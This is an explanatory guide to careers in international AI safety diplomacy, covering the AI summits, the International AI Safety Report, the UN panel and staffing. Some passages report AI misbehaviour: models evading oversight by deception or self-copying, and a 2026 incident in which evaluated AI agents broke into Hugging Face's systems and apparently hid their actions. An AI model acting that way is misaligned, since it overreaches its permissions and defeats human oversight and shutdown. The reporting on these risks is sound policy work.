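# Careers in international AI safety diplomacy: the AI summits and the International AI Safety Report

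## The AI summits, the Report and the bodies around them

In international AI safety diplomacy, governments try to agree on what dangers advanced AI poses and what to do about them. It took its present shape in November 2023, when the United Kingdom convened the first AI Safety Summit. Since then, a different country has hosted each summit, and a large group of scientists has written a shared report for the governments that attend. The United Nations has also set up its own scientific panel and forum, and a network of government institutes has begun to compare methods for testing AI models. All of these need people to draft, negotiate, organise and check facts.

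### The summits

The first summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. It covered frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. About 150 people came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or loss of control. On the second day, a number of countries and the leading developers agreed that governments should test new models before release. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government renamed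 it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

South Korea and the UK co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three texts, all included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China is not listed among the countries that agreed to any of them. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals, and to an annex on cooperation in safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer Ministerial Statement.

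The Ministerial Statement is the most technical text any of the summits has produced. It covers models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers planned to work out thresholds, the levels of capability at which the risk would be severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

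France shifted the focus away from safety at its meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025, which it called the AI Action Summit and co-hosted with India. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to EU member states, listed five topics: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The agreed statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, is mostly about access to AI, jobs and energy use. One paragraph commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but doesn't mention the thresholds.

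Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed in Paris, and this time China signed too. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for nearly opposite stated reasons. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported a speech in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that American AI must stay free of "ideological bias". The UK objected that the text did too little. Baroness Twycross (2025), a UK minister, wrote in answer to a question from a member of the House of Lords that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. She added that the UK had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

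Some people found the British explanation unconvincing. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was hard to tell which part of the statement the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal put Britain's credibility on AI safety at risk. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The prime minister's office denied that it had followed Washington's lead.

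India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Observers had expected the declaration on the Friday, but it came out late on the Saturday, endorsed by both the United States and China, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). By then 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026).

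*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, deals with development: affordable computing, skills, science, energy efficiency and the spread of useful applications. It does not contain the word "safety". The closest passage, on "Secure and Trusted AI", recognises the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. Britain endorsed this declaration after refusing the Paris one, although this one contains even less about national security. Perhaps the government's objections had softened, or perhaps a second refusal would have had worse consequences than signing a text that required so little.

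Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council named two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe" use of AI. This puts safety back on the agenda, alongside prosperity. Preparatory events called Road to Geneva will be open to businesses, researchers and civil society as well as governments. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

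### What the texts bind states to, and who negotiates them

Each of these declarations is a communiqué, a summit's agreed public statement, which unlike a treaty creates no legal duties. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participating governments "affirm", "welcome", "recognise" and "encourage", and they "resolve" only to cooperate, keep talking or support research. They agree to build risk-based policies but allow that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. They encourage companies to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities, in whatever way suits the context. No clause sets a deadline or a penalty, or gives anyone the power to check compliance.

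A state that ignores the declaration breaks no law, and later summits can drop earlier ambitions. For example, ministers from 27 countries stated an ambition on thresholds at Seoul, but the next host had other priorities and the following communiqué left the matter out. States that ratify a treaty, by contrast, take on obligations under international law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was negotiating a treaty on AI at the time of Bletchley, and the British hosts welcomed it in their summary.

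Communiqués still have some influence. At Bletchley, the United States and China agreed to one description of the risks, which officials could then quote to their own ministers. The governments there also promised to meet again in 2024, and they did. The refusal to sign in Paris had no legal effect, but it made news around the world because people read a signature as a sign of where a government stands. Officials argue over single words in these non-binding texts for the same reason.

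Bolder ideas tend to end up in a chair's summary, which a host may publish in its own name without the other governments' line-by-line approval. The Bletchley summary records three suggestions that are not in the declaration: that developers should have to prove some models safe before deploying them, that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch.

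Most of the negotiating is over before the leaders arrive. Each leader has a personal representative, called a sherpa, who negotiates with the other sherpas in advance to settle the summit's agenda and texts. The EU's preparations for signing in Paris illustrate the timetable. According to the Council of the European Union, the European Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it meant to endorse the summit's statements as a "non-binding instrument", the EU's formal term for such texts. On 2 December it received authority to negotiate. Its officials took drafts to a working party of the member states on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and someone in each capital had to read every draft and decide what to ask for. The officials also collected written comments, and they submitted the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened.

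Track 2 diplomacy consists of talks between experts outside government, held alongside official negotiation. These talks are useful between states that distrust each other because people who hold no office can try out a proposal without committing a minister to it. Before the Bletchley summit, the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK hosted discussions with the same sort of people, but these were consultations for the host government rather than track 2 talks.

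### The International AI Safety Report

The most durable product of Bletchley is probably the International AI Safety Report ("the Report"), which assesses the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. DSIT commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, with advice from an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit. Shorter Key Updates came out in October and November 2025.

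Governments called the International AI Safety Report the "State of the Science" report in 2023 and the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in 2024. A secretariat supports the writers. In general, a secretariat is the staff who organise the work of an international body or report (schedules, drafts, comments, meetings) without deciding its content.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

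The United Nations now has its own scientific body in this field, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it by a resolution of 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Its remit is wider than the Report's because it covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as the risks, but it excludes military uses. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it.

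The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. It covers seven domains, including the science of AI, economics, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI systems' capabilities. The panel also said that policymakers need good evidence before they act, but that this evidence may arrive too late to be useful. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio went further, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, either by themselves or in the hands of malicious users.

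A shorter and more pointed document followed on 21 September. That summer, while OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), the agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement of its brief on the incident, uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, restrict or shut down an AI system that acts by itself. Bengio said that three conditions that could lead to loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel partly blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what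 they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find that uncertainty reassuring.

The brief came out within weeks of the events it analysed, as an advance unedited version, in time for when world leaders gathered in New York. Working that fast requires support staff, and what the panel's secretariat may do is unusually well documented. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat under Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for technology. It includes people from two other UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The staff handle logistics and administration, and help with substance when the panel asks. They do not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

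The panel's reports feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum for governments on the subject. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026), about six times as many countries as agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UN process is separate from the summits, but the two overlap in people and timing. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti used the Dialogue to announce the dates of the 2027 summit, and the second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. A foreign ministry with a small AI team will therefore have to prepare for both at once.

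### The network of national institutes

The most technical of these bodies, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, grew out of the Seoul summit. Leaders there agreed to link their new AI safety institutes to share information about models and track incidents, according to the UK government's announcement. The network followed in November 2024, with the American institute as its first chair. NIST, the US standards agency, listed four priorities for it: research, best practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and including countries at all stages of development.

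The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed the new name on 9 December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK became the network's coordinator. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. China and India have both signed summit declarations but are not members.

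The title no longer includes "safety", and neither do the titles of the summits, but the members still work to find out what AI models can do and how far to trust the tests. In July 2026 they met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for third-party evaluators on how to define what a test is for, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper logs. Individual institutes also wrote about open questions. Canada's discussed how much evaluators should disclose, given that details of tests on weapons or hacking could help people cause harm, and France's discussed what to test first when time and computing power are short. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

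## The government teams that ran the summits

In the summer of 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, decided to hold an AI summit. Nobody had a permanent job running one, so his government put together a team in a few months from career officials, newly hired AI researchers and volunteers from elsewhere in government. Two people from outside the usual posts led the diplomacy. One of them, Matt Clifford, answered MPs' questions a week after the summit, alongside Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official in charge of digital technology. *Oral evidence* (2023), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript of the session, shows in unusual detail what such a team does.

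### Who led the work on Bletchley

Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that helps people found technology companies, and chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The other representative, Jonathan Black, was a civil servant on leave for a fellowship at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Clifford told the MPs that both sherpas had been "hauled in from outside". He had joined the department ten weeks before the hearing, about nine weeks before the summit opened, and was leaving two days after the hearing. When asked why he wouldn't stay on at the new AI Safety Institute, he said his shareholders were patient but would not wait indefinitely.

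The prime minister appointed both representatives, so a newcomer could hardly aim for these jobs. One MP suggested that a summit every six months might justify a permanent representative. Mian replied that the department had not decided who would lead the work in future, but that it certainly needed more international expertise. Under the two representatives, career officials did the work. The officials who had handled AI in the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, also set up the summit.

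### What the team had to do

Deciding whom to invite was political. Officials had to choose among countries, companies, universities and civil society groups, and they drew up a separate list of developers for the second day. That list started with the seven American companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The team added Elon Musk's company. It also added Mistral, a young French company, because it wanted someone to speak for open-source models, which anyone can download and change. All nine companies signed the agreement on testing.

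China's participation needed the most careful planning. The team decided early that the first day would be for everyone. On the second day it ran two meetings at the same time. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, chaired one for ministers from every country at the summit, including China, and they backed the plan for the Report. Sunak chaired the other, on testing models, for close partners and the developers. When an MP asked whether China had refused to sign the testing agreement, Clifford said that nobody had ever meant to include China. He explained that Chinese and western companies did not serve each other's markets, and that the tests were too intrusive to discuss with a country outside Britain's security partnerships. His explanation may be complete, but it is also the one least likely to embarrass either side.

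Negotiating the declaration required weekly, then daily, contact with the White House and the US Department of Commerce, and a lot of time with the European Commission. Clifford also worked with the Chinese government and did some track 2 work over the summer. Governments did not agree at first on what "frontier AI" meant, and the negotiators kept the text fairly general so that everyone could sign.

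Clifford would not disclose what individual governments had argued, but he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee which questions were hardest. One was how to treat open-source models. Supporters value their transparency and do not want to depend on a few American companies, while opponents point out that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. Participants also disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects belong under "safety", and about what countries with no leading AI companies stood to gain. Negotiators would have struggled with the open-source question without understanding how the models work, and the other two questions called for knowledge beyond the models.

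Before the summit, officials also consulted people who would not be attending it. Ministers went to most of the 24 consultation events, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary updated the day before the summit opened. Participants raised deepfakes, lost jobs and bias as well as the risks of frontier AI. The summary also concluded that a single assessment of the world's evidence would be valuable, and two days later ministers agreed to produce one. It's hard to tell whether the idea came from the consultation, since officials chose what went into the summary.

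Some groups still felt shut out. Mian thought reporters had exaggerated the split between campaigners worried about present harms and companies worried about distant ones, and he pointed to the published list of civil society guests. This answers only part of the complaint, because a group that speaks only at a consultation event can influence the host but can't talk to the other governments at the summit.

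The team also prepared demonstrations, and government researchers opened each roundtable with one. In one, they varied the hints about social class in their prompts to a chatbot, and it gave less ambitious advice to a person who seemed working class. Mian admitted that much of this work had not been peer reviewed. Its main use was to give the delegates something concrete to discuss.

Workers also put up more than ten temporary structures at Bletchley Park and turned a nearby stadium into a security and accreditation centre. FCDO Services is an agency that provides services to the foreign ministry. In its *Scaling the summit*, the agency's head of sustainability described volunteering as the liaison officer for the Australian delegation. She got two ministers to the right rooms on time, arranged their meetings with other delegates and found them umbrellas in a storm. She had some guidance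 but learned most of the role as she went along, and she had volunteered partly out of curiosity about how such an event works. Volunteering let a civil servant in an unrelated job attend the two-day summit without any knowledge of AI policy. She did not describe it as a step towards a job in that field.

### How DSIT found its researchers

The demonstrations needed specialists whom the department did not have. In June 2023 Ian Hogarth arrived from outside government to chair the unit that became the Frontier AI Taskforce and later AISI. DSIT then employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience in the field. Donelan had recruited him, and he had paused his PhD in April to join. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the team had more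 than 50 years of combined experience, though this is a crude measure because the total rises with each hire.

The recruits came on different terms. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped to plan the research before the summit. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment (on loan) from a non-profit they had founded to try out new ways of governing technology. The Frontier AI Taskforce also partnered with organisations such as ARC Evals, which tested whether models could copy themselves and keep running without human help.

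Outsiders could apply for this work, but not for the sherpas' posts. The progress report of September 2023 invited applications from AI researchers, especially those interested in assessing the risks of frontier models, and separately appealed to organisations. Mian told the MPs that he had sometimes worried whether such people would come, given what companies could offer, and that the quality of those who did had pleasantly surprised him.

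The Taskforce needed civil servants as well as scientists. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street, where he had led the prime minister's domestic private office. Before that he had run a Covid strategy team and led teams working on Brexit. None of these jobs was in AI, but Hogarth wanted him because he had a reputation for recruiting and building good teams inside government.

Few of the leading figures stayed in summit work. Clifford's last duty was to take the Eurostar to brief the French negotiating team. He then went back to his company, though he later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the next government published in January 2025. Clifford believed Black was returning to his fellowship. Bengio, by contrast, went from the Taskforce's advisory board to chairing the Report. Mian said British officials got to know him through the board. Within months of his joining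 it, they had persuaded him to take the role.

Clifford thought the career officials had probably become the best-qualified civil servants in the world on the international side of AI. The government's page for their department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives 2026 as its final year and lists three successors: the Cabinet Office, the culture department, and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade.

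### Seoul, Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

DSIT co-hosted the second summit with South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the University of Oxford, treats Seoul as an example of joint hosting, which spreads the cost and passes on knowledge but takes more coordination and can end in deadlock. Expense records published by the UK government show that Imran Shafi, a senior DSIT official, spent a week in April 2024 travelling between Washington, New York, San Francisco and Seattle to talk to Americans about the summit. He left for Seoul five days before it opened, and the day before he left he claimed £42.25 for food for a team working late in the office.

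France, like Britain, gave the lead to someone with a business background. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, had headed the GSMA, the trade body for mobile phone operators. Outsiders could contribute without being hired, through open working groups that the organisers set up in the months before the summit. Velasco and colleagues thought others might follow this model. The organisers also chose 50 AI projects from around the world to show at the summit, according to techUK. techUK's members could put questions to DSIT officials in a one-hour webinar six days before the opening.

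In India, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology ran the summit and involved other governments in the preparations. Switzerland took a co-chair's role in the working groups. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Swiss ministry responsible for communications (UVEK) and the foreign ministry (EDA), released under Swiss transparency law, shows that it had a motive: winning the 2027 summit for Geneva. Other countries wanted the summit too, and there was no formal procedure for choosing, but in practice the current host had the deciding voice. So the Swiss kept in close touch with the Indian organisers from December 2024 and budgeted 130,000 francs for the campaign, including a stand and a Swiss event in New Delhi. In December 2025 they still had no official answer.

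According to the same papers, the government allowed no extra posts or general funds for the summit. The communications office, OFCOM, manages the project, and officials from OFCOM and the foreign ministry lead its parts. The team was to grow as the summit approached, with the ministries drawing on their existing staff. The foreign ministry's project lead is Ambassador Markus Reubi, according to ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation that hosted the launch workshop. The realistic way to join the core team was to work for one of these ministries already.

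The people at the top are the exception. In August 2026 the Swiss Federal Council made Fabiola Gianotti its delegate for the summit. She had led CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, and like Bouverot and Clifford she came to the role with a reputation and contacts made elsewhere. She has overall charge of coordination, helps set the summit's direction and is supposed to bring in senior people from Switzerland and abroad.

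Geneva will also be cheap, with a current estimate of about six million francs. The Swiss ministries UVEK and EDA put the British summit at about 43 million francs and the French one at 13 million euros before security. The British figure may be too high, or may include spending by other departments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request gave the department's own cost as £27.7 million, roughly 30 million francs. Geneva's estimate is far lower either way. The Swiss ministries planned to save money by inviting ministers rather than heads of government, whose security and protocol would add several million francs, and by holding the summit next to a large UN conference on AI that brings thousands of people to Geneva. Much of the remaining budget goes to outside suppliers, including 500,000 francs for an events agency and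 250,000 for translation in the draft budget of December 2025.

Sponsors pay part of the cost. Under the draft terms, a "gold" partner paying at least 250,000 francs would get a speaker on a panel in the official programme and six places at the invitation-only core summit. The Federal Council has since promised that sponsors will have no influence on the official agenda. That promise is hard to reconcile with selling a place on a panel, unless the organisers have changed the terms.

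People without that sort of money have had other ways to take part. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) drew on an invitation-only roundtable and an online call for input that had brought in 55 submissions by April 2026. In *Geneva as a stage*, published by the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), OFCOM's Thomas Schneider invited anyone interested in Swiss AI policy to join the discussion by sending an email. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on free expression and privacy, organised an online meeting with OFCOM that more than 65 people joined, according to its *Collective Stewardship*. Organisations can also list their own events on the summit's website, or contribute to the large side event described in digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. None of these is a job, but because the core team is so small, a good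 written submission may be the easiest way for a newcomer to get noticed by the people who run the summit.

### Whether the work achieves enough

The case for doubting that this work changes anything starts with Clifford's own evidence. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies' promise to allow testing was not a law, and that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He also said that South Korea and France had agreed to host on the understanding that their summits would also be about AI safety. France then shifted the focus away from safety, and India did not restore it. An official who spent the spring of 2024 working on risk thresholds for the Seoul statement had little to show for it two summits later.

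Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day at Bletchley, accepts a good deal of this. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he calls the agreements thin on detail and suggests that it was a mistake to call a conference a "summit". But he defends the event, arguing that no better-prepared host was competing with Britain, so the alternative was no meeting. He says governments held no such discussion when the internet was young, and people have suffered cyber attacks ever since as a result. He also argues that deadlines make bureaucracies act, and that Bletchley created a group of officials and experts who would keep meeting.

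Martin's best example is the detailed American policy on AI that came out just before the summit. The press thought Washington had upstaged Sunak, but Martin thought Sunak's summit had forced Washington to act. The summit may have affected the timing, but the White House had already been getting commitments from companies without British help. Martin is also not a distant observer, since he teaches at the school where Black held his fellowship.

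On the summits' drifting themes, he agrees with the founders less than he first appears to. He worried that talk of existential risk would draw effort away from present problems, much as warnings of a "Cyber 9/11" once distracted governments from everyday data theft. On that view, a broader agenda might be an improvement. But he was writing in 2023, and loss of control has been harder to treat as remote since the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026.

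Velasco and colleagues make the stronger case because they point to results that others can check. At Seoul, companies promised to present frameworks for managing risk by the Paris summit, which served as a deadline. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI then built on those commitments. Countries also set up safety institutes. The memo's claim that the summits gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence is harder to verify from outside. Its thirty authors include Bengio and two people from Google DeepMind, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it. These contributors knew the summits well but had reasons to view them favourably.

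In January 2025, weeks before the Paris summit, they already feared that the series would lose its focus. They thought it depended too much on each host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly, and that later hosts might know less about advanced AI. They proposed dividing the summits in two. A core group of about sixteen members, including the United States, China and the EU, would work with the leading companies on the most advanced systems. The host could also run a broader programme on AI in the public interest.

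They also proposed several ways to stop knowledge from disappearing after each meeting:

- Countries would bid to host, with the choice rotating between regions and settled two years in advance.
- The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika" and plan the agenda over several years.
- Technical experts and ministers would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises.
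- A small core team would stay in place from one summit to the next, and each host would add its own staff.

Governments have informally taken up some of the memo's proposals. UVEK and EDA describe "a sort of troika" of hosts, and by February 2026 the United Arab Emirates was in line to host in 2028, which gives it the two years the memo recommended. But nobody protected a place for advanced AI on the agenda in New Delhi, and Geneva's organisers still come from the host's ministries. The proposed core team would matter most to people who want a career in this work, because it would create jobs that outlast a single summit. Without one, a person who wants to work on several summits in a row needs an employer that will keep them on between summits, such as a ministry, a safety institute or a research group.

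## Who writes and runs the International AI Safety Report

Unlike the summits, the Report has something close to a permanent staff. British officials have run its secretariat since the months after Bletchley, through three more summits, and a few writers have worked on every full edition. Each edition names its contributors, including the person who helped format the citations, so outsiders can see who does the work more easily than almost anywhere else in the field.

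### The people on the contributor pages

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February, lists 33 writers besides Bengio (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, worked on the whole text. Below them were three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. There were also 24 senior advisers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The secretariat had 14 members, nine at AISI and five at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

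The 33 writers gave these affiliations:

| Employer | Writers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 14 | Stanford, Oxford, Iowa State |
| Think tanks and similar research groups | 11 | Centre for the Governance of AI, Forethought, Demos |
| Other research institutes | 4 | Inria, Alan Turing Institute |
| Independent | 2 | |
| Organisations that test AI models | 1 | Apollo Research |
| Government agencies | 1 | ARIA |

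None of the writers works for a company that builds frontier AI. A third work for think tanks and similar groups, several of which study little besides AI, so a job at one of these is a realistic base for this work. Only one employer on the list, Concordia AI in Beijing, is outside Europe and North America. The writers' nationalities may be more varied than their employers' locations, but the Expert Advisory Panel is still far more international, with members from countries as far apart as Chile, Nigeria and Indonesia.

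Some of the writers are early in their careers or come from outside computer science. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Clare has a master's degree in natural resource sciences and worked for the United Nations and several research groups before managing research at the centre. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI has a background in international relations, according to the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*. Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, was still finishing his PhD at MIT.

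Twelve of the writing group's 24 members are also listed as writers on the 2025 edition (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), and four of them (Casper, Ng, Rishi Bommasani and Vasilios Mavroudis) also worked on the 2024 interim report. The leadership changed more. Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, whose names come straight after Bengio's on the 2025 edition, advised him while he planned the next one, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants to the team. Clare and Prunkl, who took over the writing, had not written for the 2025 edition. Experience on an earlier edition helps, but the team also replaces many people between editions.

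### From a first draft to the Chair's decision

Each section's writers first summarise existing research, and they do no experiments for the Report. They then send early drafts to outside specialists. The acknowledgements list about 70 of these informal reviewers, including the economist David Autor and the forecaster Eli Lifland.

The team then combines the sections and sends the whole draft to a much wider group of readers. The Expert Advisory Panel and the senior advisers review it. In 2026 the team also sent the draft to 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Bengio decide which comments to act on.

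As Chair, Bengio decides the report's scope, chooses its writers and settles the final wording, according to the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The panel meets at least twice and sees a near-final draft. If its members still disagree, the Chair makes the final decision on matters of substance, and a member who objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Officials wrote these rules for the first report, but they were still on the UK government's website in July 2025, when the second was in preparation.

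This gives one scientist a lot of power. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that inspired the Report, has governments approve the summary of each of its reports line by line, but no government has that power over the Report. Casper said on The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) that the process was not sealed off from governments or industry, but that the writers did not have to accept comments from either. One very prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph in the first chapter and failed to get it changed.

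The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) made a stronger claim about the previous edition, that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content. That is hard to accept literally when officials and companies both comment on drafts. Casper's account, that they can argue and the writers can say no, is more believable. The remaining worry is that Bengio himself has strong and well-known views on the dangers of AI, though he has at least appointed people who don't share them. Sayash Kapoor, one of the 2026 writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are among the best-known sceptics of predictions of AI catastrophe.

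Matt Clifford had expected a somewhat different arrangement when he gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee after Bletchley. When an MP asked who would be in the writing group, he replied that it was effectively a small secretariat, which "will physically type the report", and that the scientific expertise would come from the panel. Within three months the rules provided for a separate group of writers appointed by the Chair, and the panel's job was to comment on drafts. That change created paid work for dozens of researchers who would never have been their country's nominee.

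Clifford also expected the nominees to come from outside government and to be mostly academics. Some fit that description, but the UK government's July 2025 list of panel members includes France's national coordinator for AI, a deputy director in Kenya's ICT ministry and the chief scientific adviser at DSIT. Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer. Judging by the people AISI later tried to hire for the secretariat, Clifford was right that it would not consist of academic experts in AI.

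### Getting in as a writer

Mila employs the writers on contract. Early in 2024 it published a *Call for applications* for writers to work on the interim report, full time, for one or two weeks that March. Each writer would draft one or more sections of one to ten pages each, with a balanced review of the literature, and get comments from experts. They would then revise the text in response to the panel and others, and check it again after the central writers had edited it. Mila offered pay and credit as a co-author.

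Applicants had to be close to finishing a PhD or have equivalent experience. They also needed real expertise in at least one of four areas:

- misuse of AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and help with weapons
- risks to society as a whole, such as unemployment or people ceding control to AI
- ways of measuring what frontier AI can do
- risk management and the safety of complex systems

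Mila ruled out anyone who worked for a commercial company, and wanted people with links to leading academic programmes or to civil society groups working on AI. It also asked for people who could write clearly for policymakers and deal with "stakeholders", which in this job means dozens of reviewers with conflicting views. It encouraged applications from citizens of countries with little voice in AI policy.

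It is less clear how the team found its new writers for 2026. One of them, Tiancheng Hu, was a PhD student in computation, cognition and language, and co-wrote the section on current capabilities. According to the University of Cambridge, he was the only researcher there selected for the writing group. His case suggests that someone near the end of a PhD with the right specialism, the standard in 2024, is still a plausible candidate. Clare's case suggests that the team does accept people who meet the "or equivalent" part of that standard.

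A contract can last only a fortnight, and most contributors work on the Report alongside a research job. They benefit from the credit and from the people they meet. The lead writers commit for much longer, since planning for the 2026 edition began a year before publication.

### Getting in through the secretariat

Working for the secretariat is closer to an ordinary job. In 2024, after the interim report came out in May, AISI advertised for three "experienced policy officials" to work on the full edition. A copy of the Civil Service advert, *Senior Policy Adviser, International AI Safety Report (AI Safety Institute)*, remains on Rest Less, a British jobs site.

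The project manager would keep the writers on schedule by setting detailed timetables for drafting and review, running workshops, and setting priorities when time was short. They would also oversee the references, figures and quality checks, recruit and onboard writers and senior advisers where the team lacked expertise, and manage the budget.

The official in charge of report delivery would deal with Bengio and his lab, and consult the science secretary, the government's chief scientific adviser and AI specialists across Whitehall. The job also included designing the peer review, planning publicity and working with a publishing firm on how the Report would look.

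The third post, in international engagement, was the most diplomatic. Its holder would support the panel, which the advert described as a high-profile group of senior scientists and officials, by arranging its meetings, keeping its members informed and helping them review drafts. The holder would also work with other governments on their proposals and help plan the Report's long-term future.

On The AI Policy Podcast, Clare said that the secretariat was only responsible for delivering the Report. The advert describes somewhat wider duties, including finding the writers and designing the review, which can affect the Report's content even if the secretariat writes none of it. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat also advises the Chair on whom to appoint and how to make the text useful to policymakers. Bengio, as Chair, still makes the decisions, but the secretariat's work is not purely clerical.

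I found no newer advert for the team. AISI recruits policy analysts and "operators" as well as researchers and engineers, so its careers page is the obvious place to look for openings. It is less clear what the five people at Mila do, because the contributor pages list their names but not their jobs. Mila contracts the writers, so some of the five presumably handle those contracts.

### Reviewing and national nomination

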